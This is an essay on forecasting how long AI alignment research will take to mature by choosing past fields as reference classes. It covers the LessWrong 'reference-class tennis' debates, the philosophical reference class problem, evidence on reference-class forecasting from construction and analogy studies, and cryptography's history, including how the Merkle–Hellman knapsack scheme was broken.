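# Reference-class tennis: choosing past fields to estimate how long AI alignment will take to mature

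## The question, and where the phrase "reference-class tennis" comes from

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and people inside and outside it want to know how long it will take to mature. A popular way to estimate this is to pick an older field, count the years it needed, and subtract the years alignment has already had. Estimates based on cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics differ by decades, and anyone who dislikes one estimate can reject the comparison and propose another, an exchange known as reference-class tennis.

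In 2023 a commenter on an online forum estimated how long alignment would take to mature, based on how demanding new fields develop. The commenter wrote that such a field begins with a few visionaries whose ideas are so compelling that they attract the young talent, who mostly add details. A younger generation seriously criticizes the founders only 20 to 30 years later, and the field needs at least 30 to 40 years to become "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for research within a settled framework. Alignment was then perhaps 10 to 15 years old, so the commenter estimated that it needed at least another 25 to 35 years.

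The subtraction is wrong, since 30 to 40 years less 10 to 15 leaves 15 to 30. The larger problem is that nobody can check the 30-to-40-year figure, because the commenter named no field that had taken that long, no event from which to start the count, and no test for whether a field had matured. The commenter also could not think of anyone who had sped the process up, but that is weak evidence without a list of fields to check. Another reader brought up quantum mechanics, which is about a century old. In that reader's experience, many professors still refuse to discuss what the theory means, and only the younger physicists are willing to. Yet its calculations have worked for most of that century, and the estimate gives no way to decide whether the field counts as mature.

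The number may still be a fair impression from someone who has watched several fields mature, and it matters because it affects which research to start. A theoretical programme that needs 25 years to produce useful results is a poor choice for someone who expects AI systems more capable than people within ten years, unless something slows AI down. It looks much better to someone who expects such systems to take 40 years.

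The number also affects whether hiring helps. The commenter was replying to an essay whose author worried that leading alignment researchers each strike out in a new direction, so that adding more of them hardly shortens the wait. If every direction would succeed after exactly 30 years, starting ten of them still means waiting 30 years. A reader objected that completion times are more likely random. Suppose each direction finishes after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 30 years, independently of the others. The first of *n* directions then finishes after an average of 30/*n* years, or three years for ten directions. If no direction can finish in under *m* years and the mean is still 30, the expected wait becomes *m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*, so ten directions with a 20-year minimum take 21 years. These calculations optimistically assume that every direction would eventually work.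 The disagreement is therefore mostly about the minimum, which is large if fields mature on a generational timescale.

### What "mature" could mean

A field's maturation time is the number of years from a chosen start date to a chosen end point. Both choices are open. People who call a field mature usually have one of four end points in mind, and often don't say which:

- Self-sustaining: the field survives without its founders and first funders. Chemistry lost Antoine Lavoisier to the guillotine in 1794 and carried on.
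- Agreed definitions: researchers mean the same things by their central terms. Chemists met at Karlsruhe in 1860 because they still did not agree on what "atom" and "molecule" meant.
- Working methods: the field has techniques that reliably do what they are for. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply.
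- Standard practice: the people who do the practical work use those techniques as routine. Hospitals made hand disinfection routine only decades after Semmelweis.

The choice of when to call a field mature can outweigh every other factor in the estimate. Dating chemistry's maturity to when the field could do without Lavoisier gives an answer more than sixty years shorter than dating it to when chemists agreed on what an atom is.

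A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one, such as a hundred fields sampled by a rule fixed in advance. Reference-class forecasting, also called taking the outside view, starts from the spread of outcomes in that set before looking at the details of the new case. Forecasting from those details is called the inside view. An analogy, such as "cryptography took this long", compares the new case with one or a few past cases, which are too few or too loosely similar to give a spread.

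### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "reference-class tennis" comes from arguments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, over whether people can learn much about machine intelligence from history. In early 2010, a user called taw argued that people should dismiss the Singularity, the idea that AI will at some point improve itself explosively. Taw grouped belief in the Singularity with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true by taw's count.

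Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who did expect such an explosion, replied that he did not believe in "Reference Class Tennis". He accepted that past cases predict well in some settings, and experiments on people's plans for homework and Christmas shopping support this. He argued that this works when a forecaster has a dozen past cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. But someone looking 20 years ahead, he argued, has perhaps a hundred reference classes to choose from, and choosing one assumes the conclusion.

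Others in the thread answered with cases where predicting from history had worked better than reasoning from the details. In the 1890s people feared that coal would run out, but growth continued. After big election wins, commentators announce that one party will rule for good, and then it loses. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear weapons, powered flight, the moon landing and the internet, where he thought people who reasoned about the technology had done better than people who said that nothing like it had ever happened. Neither list proves much, since both sides picked their examples knowing how they had turned out.

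That February, Yudkowsky (2010) compared three forecasts of self-improving AI in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Taw put it in the class of failed prophecies and forecast that nothing would happen. The economist Robin Hanson used past jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farmers every 860, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated to a next phase with a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky's own class, if he had to choose one, had two members, the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution. From these he concluded that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. He pointed out that whichever forecast came true, its proponent could say afterwards that AI had obviously resembled his class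 all along, so the similarity would not help predict the outcome. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vaguer predictions.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent a great deal of time on the detailed arguments and that it was unfair to cast him as trying to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He saw the outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Near the outside end, people reason from surface features whose usefulness is widely known, and near the inside end they reason from hidden mechanisms through longer chains of inference. He thought the issue was how well grounded each set of concepts is. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but maintained that he had done so in the growth-rate post by treating any further argument as a sign of pride. A third commenter drew what seems the right distinction, between predicting that a certain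 kind of evidence will turn out weak and refusing to hear it. By that distinction, a person can reasonably say that alignment will take as long as cryptography did, provided they don't refuse to consider differences between the two fields that others point out.

LessWrong's reference entry *Inside/Outside View* associates the phrase with Yudkowsky and describes how such disputes end. One person thinks the internet belongs in the same class as the invention of agriculture, and another thinks it belongs with television. If both appeal to the outside view, they have nothing more to say except "I'm taking my reference class and going home!"

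Yudkowsky used the phrase again in 2012, against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might develop as a tool, the way Google Maps works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a brain, and that even the program that won Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, so anyone would struggle to find out why it recommended a film. He also objected to the method, complaining that everybody arrives with a favourite comparison: Hanson with farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the steady doubling of computer power, and now Karnofsky with map software. He found it easier to argue with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because they would describe a particular design and discuss how it would behave.

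When challenged, Yudkowsky listed three signs of reference-class tennis. First, there are many possible classes, and each person has a different favourite. Second, the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, if those members form a natural group at all. Third, the person citing the class uses it to try to shut down further argument.

A commenter who had often sided with Yudkowsky, and had used the phrase himself, began to doubt it. Under this definition, anyone playing reference-class tennis is already wrong and behaving badly, so applying the label assumes that the comparison is bad, which is the point in dispute. The same commenter observed that someone can win the game while pretending not to play, by declaring that the topic belongs to the class of things best understood through low-level detail. Another participant wrote that the phrase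 could only be a slur on the other side's argument, though such slurs are sometimes deserved. Yudkowsky asked in reply which of the three marks was missing in Karnofsky's case, but granted that Karnofsky had tried to close off discussion only a little, and less than Hanson had.

Yudkowsky's complaint is a good one, and it applies to arguments about how fast fields mature. Having many candidate classes is nobody's fault, and shutting down argument is bad manners but doesn't make a comparison unsound. Only the similarity test, which asks whether alignment is further from the past fields than they are from each other, can show that a comparison is bad. That test is easier to pass than it looks. Cryptography and bioethics have so little in common that alignment is probably no further from either than they are from each other. A class made of such different fields passes the test, but its outcomes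 vary so widely that the forecast may be of little use.

### The older problem underneath

One person working alone can face the same difficulty. John Venn, the logician known for the Venn diagram, described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that moving to Madeira harms nine in ten of the English people who do it, but helps nine in ten of the people with consumption (tuberculosis) who do. John Smith is English and has consumption, so the two groups suggest opposite answers about whether he should go.

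Both figures can be correct whether all consumptive English people benefit from Madeira or none do, if such people make up less than a tenth of the English group and less than a tenth of the consumptive group. So the two statistics together leave John Smith's chances anywhere between zero and one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use.

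Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as frequency, suggested using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that means looking for records of consumptive English people in Madeira. This is sensible advice where records are plentiful, but for alignment they run out almost at once. There are many research fields, but far fewer study something that may actively work against the researchers. If we also require that the first serious failure might be too large to learn from, as some people believe of AI, it is hard to name a single past field that qualifies. Each requirement makes the class more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it, and Reichenbach's rule does not say how many cases are enough.

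Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that giving up the frequency definition does not remove the problem, because versions of it also arise for people who take probabilities to be degrees of belief or physical tendencies. If each probability is stated relative to a named class, the different figures don't contradict one another, but someone who has to act still needs to know which figure to use. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, used his own lifespan to show that choosing a class can be circular. The right class depends on all the evidence relevant to how long he will live, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already having some probabilities.

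Choosing a comparison for alignment is circular in the same way. Large companies pay for much of the research, but that makes cryptography, with its long history of government secrecy, a worse comparison only if the source of funding changes how fast fields mature. That is one of the things a forecaster would hope to learn from past fields.

### Alchemy on both sides of the net

People can play reference-class tennis even when they agree on the comparison. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare alignment with alchemy to discourage optimism in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that in an immature field, an outsider can't infer from the number of plans that any of them has a chance. AI companies' safety researchers have put forward half a dozen plans, but if alchemists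 in the year 1100 had offered as many for turning lead into gold, all of them would have failed, as would every cure for rabies from doctors who believed in the four humours.

They say experts in a mature field would have theories about what changes inside an AI system as it becomes more capable, would test those theories against data, and would know which parts of the system to monitor and what each signal meant. Their example of monitoring without such a theory is the *Titan* submersible, whose operator, OceanGate, fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges showed a permanent change in strain, but nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Among the four end points, their standard is a demanding version of working methods, because it would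 exclude a company like OceanGate, which had instruments but no way to tell which readings were dangerous.

Alexey Guzey used the same history to encourage people to join the field. In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, an essay that appears to date from 2023, he asked readers to imagine looking at alchemy in 1700. They would have seen centuries of failure and concluded that it was a waste of time, just as better equipment and a turn from mystical goals to the systematic study of materials were producing chemistry. He told similar stories about powered flight and neural networks, and wrote that such transitions "are the norm". His evidence that alignment had reached a similar turning point was mainly one paper, in which Collin Burns and colleagues showed a way to learn something about what a language model treats as true without human-labelled answers. He also admitted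 that he did not know whether the change was under way.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment today to chemistry in 1100, and Guzey compares it to chemistry in 1700, but they hardly disagree about the past. The dates come from their opinions of present-day alignment research, so we can't use the history of chemistry to tell which is right. If alignment matures at the pace chemistry did, starting from 1100 makes the wait about six centuries longer than starting from 1700.

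Each side has also chosen its examples selectively. Guzey lists three pursuits that eventually succeeded, but to show that such transitions are the norm, he would also need to count the pursuits that never did, such as astrology and perpetual motion. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the alchemists by their failure to make gold, which no chemical process could have done. But alchemists had working methods for humbler tasks, such as distilling liquids and preparing acids, and chemists kept those methods. A reader can tell whether today's alignment techniques are more like the recipes for acid or the recipes for gold only by examining the techniques themselves.

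Guzey also acknowledges that the chemists never achieved the alchemists' big goal of turning lead into gold. People eventually did this in tiny amounts, but they needed atomic physics. Chemistry still became a self-sustaining field with agreed definitions, working methods and adoption of those methods by industry. Alignment could reach the same four end points without providing a way to control a system more capable than its makers.

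## How forecasting from past cases is done, and what tests of it found

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) set out a procedure for forecasting from past cases in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They thought forecasters pay too much attention to the details of the case at hand, even when those details are scanty and unreliable, and too little to how similar cases turned out. A builder, for example, will finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each problem is unlikely, but if ten problems could each delay the work, independently and with a 10% chance, the chance that none does is only about 35%. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take, without trying to work out how this one might go wrong.

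### The five steps

Their running example is a publisher who has read a manuscript, liked it, and wants to forecast its sales.

1. Choose a reference class, such as books on the same topic.
2. Find or estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class. Here the average book sells 4,000 copies. The publisher should also estimate the spread, for example by asking what proportion of such books sell more than 15,000.
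3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher expects 12,000 copies.
4. Judge predictability, which is how closely forecasts based on such details have matched outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Without records, the publisher can estimate how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If that proportion is *p*, then 2*p* − 1 is a rough measure of predictability. Coin-flipping gives 0, and being right 80% of the time gives 0.6.
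5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average.

The formula for the last step is:

corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For the book, this is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The formula corrects a common mistake. An editor who finds only one manuscript in twenty more impressive than this one will tend to predict sales in the top 5%. That would make sense if first impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they had no predictive value, the editor's best guess would be sales of 4,000 for every manuscript, however good it seemed. Someone using the formula will almost never forecast a runaway success. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this drawback because a forecaster with weak evidence can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

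Knowing the details also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − predictability²) times as wide as the range for its class. It is 92% as wide when predictability is 0.4, and 80% as wide when it is 0.6. People relying on their own judgement give much narrower ranges. When researchers asked for ranges with a 98% chance of containing the right answer, the answer typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. By that standard, the forum commenter who gave alignment another 25 to 35 years was probably far too precise.

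The formula for a field's maturation time is easy to use, but the three numbers it requires are hard to get. Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed the trade-off in choosing a class, which they illustrated with forecasting a new novel's sales. All hardcover novels make a large class with a well-known distribution, but they have little in common. The author's own previous books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one could easily outsell them all. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

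They also suggested forecasting a different quantity. Development costs may be impossible to compare across technologies, but percentage budget overruns are easier to compare, because planners in very different industries are unrealistic for similar reasons. This approach doesn't carry over well to research fields, which seldom begin with a schedule to overrun.

Kahneman and Tversky classed predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an "essentially unique" problem. They thought there was so little relevant information about similar cases that experts would have to rely on the details of the problem alone. Of their examples, this is the closest to asking when alignment will have working methods. Even now it is hard to give a single date for the cure, because doctors cure most children who have the most common childhood leukaemia, while some adult forms still kill most patients.

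They were more hopeful about another long-range question, England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport in the year 2000. No data on that existed either, but a forecaster could start from England's market share at the time in various other technologies and adjust for the trend. For alignment, a forecaster could similarly start from how long past fields took to mature and adjust if fields now mature faster. That requires evidence of such a trend as well as a good sample of fields.

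Kahneman and Tversky had enough experience using the procedures to think them feasible, but they wrote that the procedures had "not been subjected to systematic evaluation" and offered them as suggestions.

### Roads, dams and buildings

Most of the later evidence comes from construction. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, described how planners can base a forecast on comparable past projects. They look up how far those projects went over budget, decide how much risk of an overrun they can accept, and raise the new budget to match. If half of past road projects overran by more than 15%, a government that wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 15% to the engineers' estimate. Britain made the method mandatory for large government projects in 2003. The American Planning Association recommended it in 2005, but this had little effect on American practice.

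Before the change, a review for the British Treasury found an average cost overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found an average overrun of 5% across 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019.

Part of that fall is automatic, since a bigger budget is harder to exceed even if forecasting hasn't improved. But simply padding the budgets would have led to large underspends, so an average this close to zero suggests that the class gave planners about the right correction. The class was much less informative about individual projects. One came in 58% under budget and another went 176% over, and the standard deviation was about 40 percentage points. A transport ministry with 39 projects can tolerate that spread because the errors partly cancel, but someone forecasting alignment has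 only one field to forecast.

The before-and-after comparison is also rough, because the Treasury's 50 projects were not all transport projects. So Park added 68 American transport projects, whose planners had simulated possible costs instead of using reference classes. American planners aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget, and 53% of their projects did. British planners aimed for 50%, and 62% of their projects stayed within budget. Park counts the extra 12 points as a success, but an accurate 50% budget would be exceeded half the time, and with 39 projects the difference could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the American shortfall, though the two countries may differ in other ways. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst.

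Other researchers have had mixed results, as Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) found when they reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting*. Several of the findings they collected bear on how far the method can stretch:

- Batselier and Vanhoucke forecast the cost of a construction project from four reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works. Reference classes beat two standard techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.
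- Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 public buildings in Turkey. Reference-class forecasts were the most accurate before the design was finished, but statistical models did better once detailed estimates existed.
- Fridgeirsson looked at 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent reason to adopt the method, since the road administration's existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.
- Jenkins and colleagues examined 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference-class forecasts would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

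The Turkish result is mildly encouraging for using past fields to forecast alignment, because alignment is still at an early stage, where nobody has the equivalent of a finished design and the details are least informative. The result on similarity is discouraging, because if the records of construction projects in general can be too dissimilar to help forecast an office project, bioethics may not help much with forecasting alignment.

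Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues blame optimism, deliberate lowballing by people who want their projects approved, and a tendency to insist that "our project is different". Peter Love and his colleagues think complexity and ordinary error explain more, and point out that estimators can also be too pessimistic. The causes hardly matter when setting a road budget, so long as the next road overruns for the same reasons as the last hundred, but they matter a great deal for a new kind of case, because they determine whether old overruns are a guide to it.

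### Tests of analogies

Most people who compare alignment with cryptography have only that one familiar case in mind. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this habit among private-equity investors, who buy companies hoping to sell them at a profit. Forecasts based on a whole class of comparable investments did better than forecasts based on a few analogies the investor knew well. This may be the most relevant experiment for reference-class tennis, because it suggests that both players would do better to pool their favourite cases. But an investor can find many past deals in which the buyer had the same aim, and can usually learn within years how each one turned out.

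In a second test, on film revenues, Lovallo and colleagues tried a compromise between the broad class and the close analogy, which they called similarity-based forecasting. The forecaster keeps the whole class but gives more weight to the cases that experts judge most similar. If three past films earned $20 million, $40 million and $90 million, and experts consider the third twice as similar to the new film as either of the others, the plain average is $50 million and the weighted average is $60 million. In the test, similarity-based forecasting beat regression models, which estimate revenue from measured features of past films.

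Similarity weighting seems well suited to research fields because a forecaster can give computer security more weight than bioethics, as the closer field, without excluding bioethics. It also makes disagreements easier to see, since two people who use the same list of fields and get different answers can compare their weights. But while film forecasters can check their weights against the next year's releases, nobody can do that for a 30-year forecast, so a person who wants a particular answer can still get it by adjusting the weights.

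Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tried to make the use of analogies more disciplined. Experts listed past cases similar to a current conflict, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from those answers, so that the experts could not adjust it to fit their hunches. Across eight conflicts, experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though they may simply have known more about conflicts.

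Going from 32% to 46% is a real improvement, but the experts were still wrong more often than right. Their task was also easier than forecasting a field, because they chose from a short list of decisions that the parties might make. They did not have to predict the decade in which something would happen or argue about whether it had happened.

A study of a larger undertaking supports forecasting from past cases less than it appears to. For *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues (2019) gave a class of business students a disguised description of a real European space mission. They called the students semi-experts and reported 55 of them in the abstract but 53 in the text. Every student correctly answered two yes-or-no questions, about whether the probe would find water and take close-up pictures.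 For the third and last question, the students chose one of five bands for the share of the mission's five scientific objectives it would achieve, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right.

Working alone and unaided, 12 of 53 students (22.64%) chose the right band. Two days later, after recalling and rating analogies, 12 of 44 (27.27%) did. The number of correct answers was the same, so the higher percentage could be due entirely to students missing the second round. Groups of six or seven who discussed their analogies did much better, but there were only seven groups, of which four (57.14%) were right. The groups also had about two hours and an internet connection, and most members had already answered the same question twice. Analogies may have helped them, but the design cannot separate their effect from that of the extra time, practice, discussion or finding the mission online.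 Green and Armstrong, however, found that collaboration did not help.

### Twenty-six false alarms

Careful rules did not prevent problems when Green and Armstrong themselves applied structured analogies to global warming. They treated concern about it as an "alarm" and looked for earlier alarms with known outcomes. To qualify, an alarm had to involve a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment, have the backing of scientists, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. They asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest cases, screened the suggestions, coded each case's features and outcome, and planned to derive the forecast by a mechanical rule fixed in advance. This process produced 26 analogies.

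The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach. In late 2013 he checked the two cases he knew something about: radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes and can cause lung cancer, and the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer. Green and Armstrong had scored each original warning 1 if it was right, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect was in the opposite direction. They gave both cases −1.

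Gelman had the impression that most experts believe wiring has no effect on cancer, so its score should have been 0. Taken literally, the radon score of −1 means that radon in the home saves lives, whereas the usual estimate was that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had also coded the government's radon policy as harmful. The policy was mostly advice to test homes and fix the worst ones, and Gelman guessed that most observers would say it saved lives at a reasonable cost. A commenter, apparently Phil Price, who had worked with Gelman on radon, recoded the case, changing the accuracy score from −1 to 1 and the policy's effect from harmful to uncertain.

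Gelman checked only two of the 26 cases and did not pick them at random. But both errors were in the same direction, and another commenter noticed that none of the 26 warnings had a score of 1. With those codings, a mechanical rule could hardly avoid forecasting another false alarm, and Green concluded that fear of global warming would fade as the others had. The rule left no room for his and Armstrong's judgment in the last step, but they had already used it to choose and code the cases.

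Gelman had another objection, which no recoding would fix. Wiring and radon could harm only a limited number of people, while the feared effects of climate change include melting ice caps and the flooding of Bangladesh. He didn't rule out learning about large risks from small ones, but thought the forecaster would have to build the difference in scale into the model.

A table of research fields with their start and maturity dates would have the same weakness. Someone who believes alignment will take 50 years can date cryptography's maturity to the 1990s, while someone who expects ten can pick an earlier date by which it had working methods. A sensible precaution is to have people with no stake in the answer do the coding, preferably without knowing what the dates are for. Then showing the results to specialists in each field would help catch errors, just as Gelman's years of work on radon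 let him find the radon error quickly.

### The 2021 dispute over the "outside view"

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (June 2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked people to stop using the phrase "outside view". He had once recommended the outside view himself, after reading about the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which some amateurs did remarkably well. Since then he had heard people apply the term to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He objected that people were using the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to support methods that nobody had tested in the same way.

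Kokotajlo thought the outside view works best when there are plenty of past cases. He had heard someone say that any attempt to understand the takeoff of an AI more capable than people must use the outside view, because no one has ever seen such a takeoff, and he thought this was backwards. No earlier field was quite like alignment either, which makes the details hard to interpret but doesn't make past fields more informative.

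Yudkowsky, who had been attacking loose uses of the outside view since 2010, predicted in the comments that the ban would fail because people would keep picking whichever cases gave the answer they wanted and would call it "reference class forecasting" instead. He repeated his similarity test and said that a forecaster whose case fails it has only an analogy. In his view, the experiments that support the outside view all had people predict another case from the same set as the past ones. He said that using delays from previous years to predict how late this year's Christmas presents will be is very different from choosing five historical events that ended the same way and declaring that a sixth will too. Kokotajlo agreed and added "analogy" to his list of replacement terms.

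Another commenter was not convinced that forecasting Christmas presents differs in kind from forecasting AI. A person forecasting presents still has to judge that this year belongs with the others, and choose whether to count the last ten years, their adult years or their whole life, though these judgements are far easier than those about AI. The commenter thought all forecasting tools were open to motivated reasoning, and did not think reference classes were worse than the rest.

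A further reply drew on Tetlock's tournaments. Forecasters there could have put any political question into many different classes, with no clear principle for choosing, yet they seem to have chosen adequately. This is some evidence that people can find a usable class among many candidates. But the participants were mostly forecasting events a few months or years ahead and found out how they had done, whereas someone who picks a bad class for a 30-year forecast gets no such correction.

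The evidence from construction favours the view that similarity is a matter of degree, but in practice it supports most of Yudkowsky's position, because similarity can still fall too low for a class to be useful. His test has the advantage that people can apply it before they know the outcome. They must first agree on how to measure similarity, though, since two fields may be equally mathematical but have very different sources of funding.

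The same thread contains an example of how this goes wrong. A few years earlier, some people had argued that AI systems reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level intelligence would come with human-level computing power. A commenter suggested checking this against the class of earlier occasions when clever people had compared AI to insects. Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that computers reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks had made similar comparisons around 1990. The commenter reasoned that if people had compared such different machines to insects, the new comparison was weak evidence. Another participant replied that Bostrom's line was probably a quip, which would take it out of the class. The first commenter agreed that it might be, and that the older comparisons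 were mostly casual, but still thought they were a reason to distrust the newer ones. The discussion was productive because they argued about the details of each case.

Later reviewers of *Taboo "Outside View"* on LessWrong thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One objected that people taboo a word to remind themselves what they mean by it and needn't give it up permanently. Another kept using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying either is better. Kokotajlo called the more moderate advice sensible but stood by his own version. He said the disagreement was partly about whether the taboo had helped or harmed conversations, which a poll might settle.

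Banning the phrase would not solve the reference class problem. *Multitudinous outside views*, written in 2020 by a forecaster who had done well in Tetlock's tournaments, gives examples where the obvious classes are useless. Tesla's share price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but was now $1,800. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or his family, where his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators with small nuclear arsenals who had watched Muammar Gaddafi give up his weapons programme and die would be a much better fit, but Kim is the only one.

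The forecaster advised using several classes, but readers complained that this did not explain how to choose or weigh them. One offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year. The forecaster replied that people need a model of what drives the outcome before they can tell what to compare, and that weights were not really the answer. If share prices move randomly, for instance, the useful record is how much similar shares have fluctuated rather than past prices. Similarly, if fields mature through the accumulated work of their researchers, the number of people who worked on cryptography as it matured is more informative than the number of years it took.

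## Cryptography as the comparison

Cryptographers design ways to keep information secret, or to prove who sent it, against clever adversaries. On an online forum, a commenter who knew the field used it to argue that alignment will be slow. The commenter wrote that cryptographers took decades to define "security" exactly and to find methods that met the definition, and that all the earliest public-key methods people deployed turned out to be breakable. The commenter expected alignment to take even longer because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments are harder to run.

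Whether "decades" is right depends on the dates.

### Two places to start the count

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. He defined perfect secrecy, under which an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form. He proved that the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, achieves this, and that no method can achieve it with a shorter key. So by 1949 cryptography had an exact definition of secrecy and a method that met it, but the method doesn't work for a shop and a customer who have never met and so share no key.

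Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman addressed that problem in 1976 with public-key cryptography. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a matching private key needed to decrypt them. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had reached the same ideas a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Academics held the first annual CRYPTO conference in 1981 and founded an international association the next year.

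The year 1976 is the better starting point for a comparison with alignment, because governments did most earlier cryptography in secret and outsiders could not build on it. But researchers in 1976 already had Shannon's theory, centuries of number theory, and a new theory of which problems computers can solve quickly, and counting from that year leaves out the time this work took.

### Why an early scheme failed

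Shoup's 2004 talk *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* called the period from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s "the wild years". People invented schemes and other people attacked them, but nobody had defined exactly what a scheme was supposed to achieve. One of the schemes broken was the knapsack system of Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman, which Lagarias dates to 1978.

The system relies on the puzzle of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is generally hard for long lists, but easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones.

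1. The recipient picks an easy secret list: 2, 3, 7, 14.
2. She disguises it by multiplying each number by 12 and keeping the remainder after division by 31. This gives the public list 24, 5, 22, 13, which is no longer in an easy order.
3. A sender who wants to send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits 59.
4. The recipient multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and again keeps the remainder after division by 31. She gets 23.
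5. She solves the easy puzzle from the top. The total of 23 must include 14, which leaves 9. That must include 7, which leaves 2, so the 3 is out and the 2 is in. The bits are 1, 0, 1, 1.

An eavesdropper sees only 59 and the public list. Anyone can try every combination of four numbers, but a real list had about 100. Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, explained why the system was appealing. The general puzzle is NP-complete, one of a family of problems for which nobody has a fast method, and the best known method needed around 2⁵⁰ steps for a list of 100. The system could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA, the best-known public-key scheme of the time.

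Experts were suspicious from the beginning. A problem that is hard in its worst cases can be easy in most others, and the public lists were not even typical cases, since each was an easy list in disguise. The total also leaks information, which looked bad even though nobody found a way to exploit it. In the example, the total 59 is odd and only the second and fourth numbers on the public list are odd, so an eavesdropper knows that exactly one of those two bits is a 1.

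Adi Shamir broke the basic system in the spring of 1982 by finding traces of the disguise. Multiplying any public number by 13 gives a result just above a multiple of 31. For example, 24 × 13 is 10 × 31 plus 2, and 5 × 13 is 2 × 31 plus 3. The fractions 10/24, 2/5, 9/22 and 5/13 therefore all lie slightly below 13/31. At realistic sizes, the fractions for the smallest secret numbers agree to about 90 decimal places, which would almost never happen with random numbers. Shamir used a recent theorem by Hendrik Lenstra to find the fractions from the public list alone. The attacker doesn't need the recipient's own 13 and 31, because any pair with nearly the same ratio turns the public list back into an easy one.

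Other researchers soon broke the more elaborate versions, and some of their attacks worked without any assumption about how the designer had built the list. Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest knew about those attacks when they proposed a different knapsack scheme in *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985). Odlyzko thought it was one of the most attractive knapsack schemes that were still unbroken, but Serge Vaudenay broke it in 1998.

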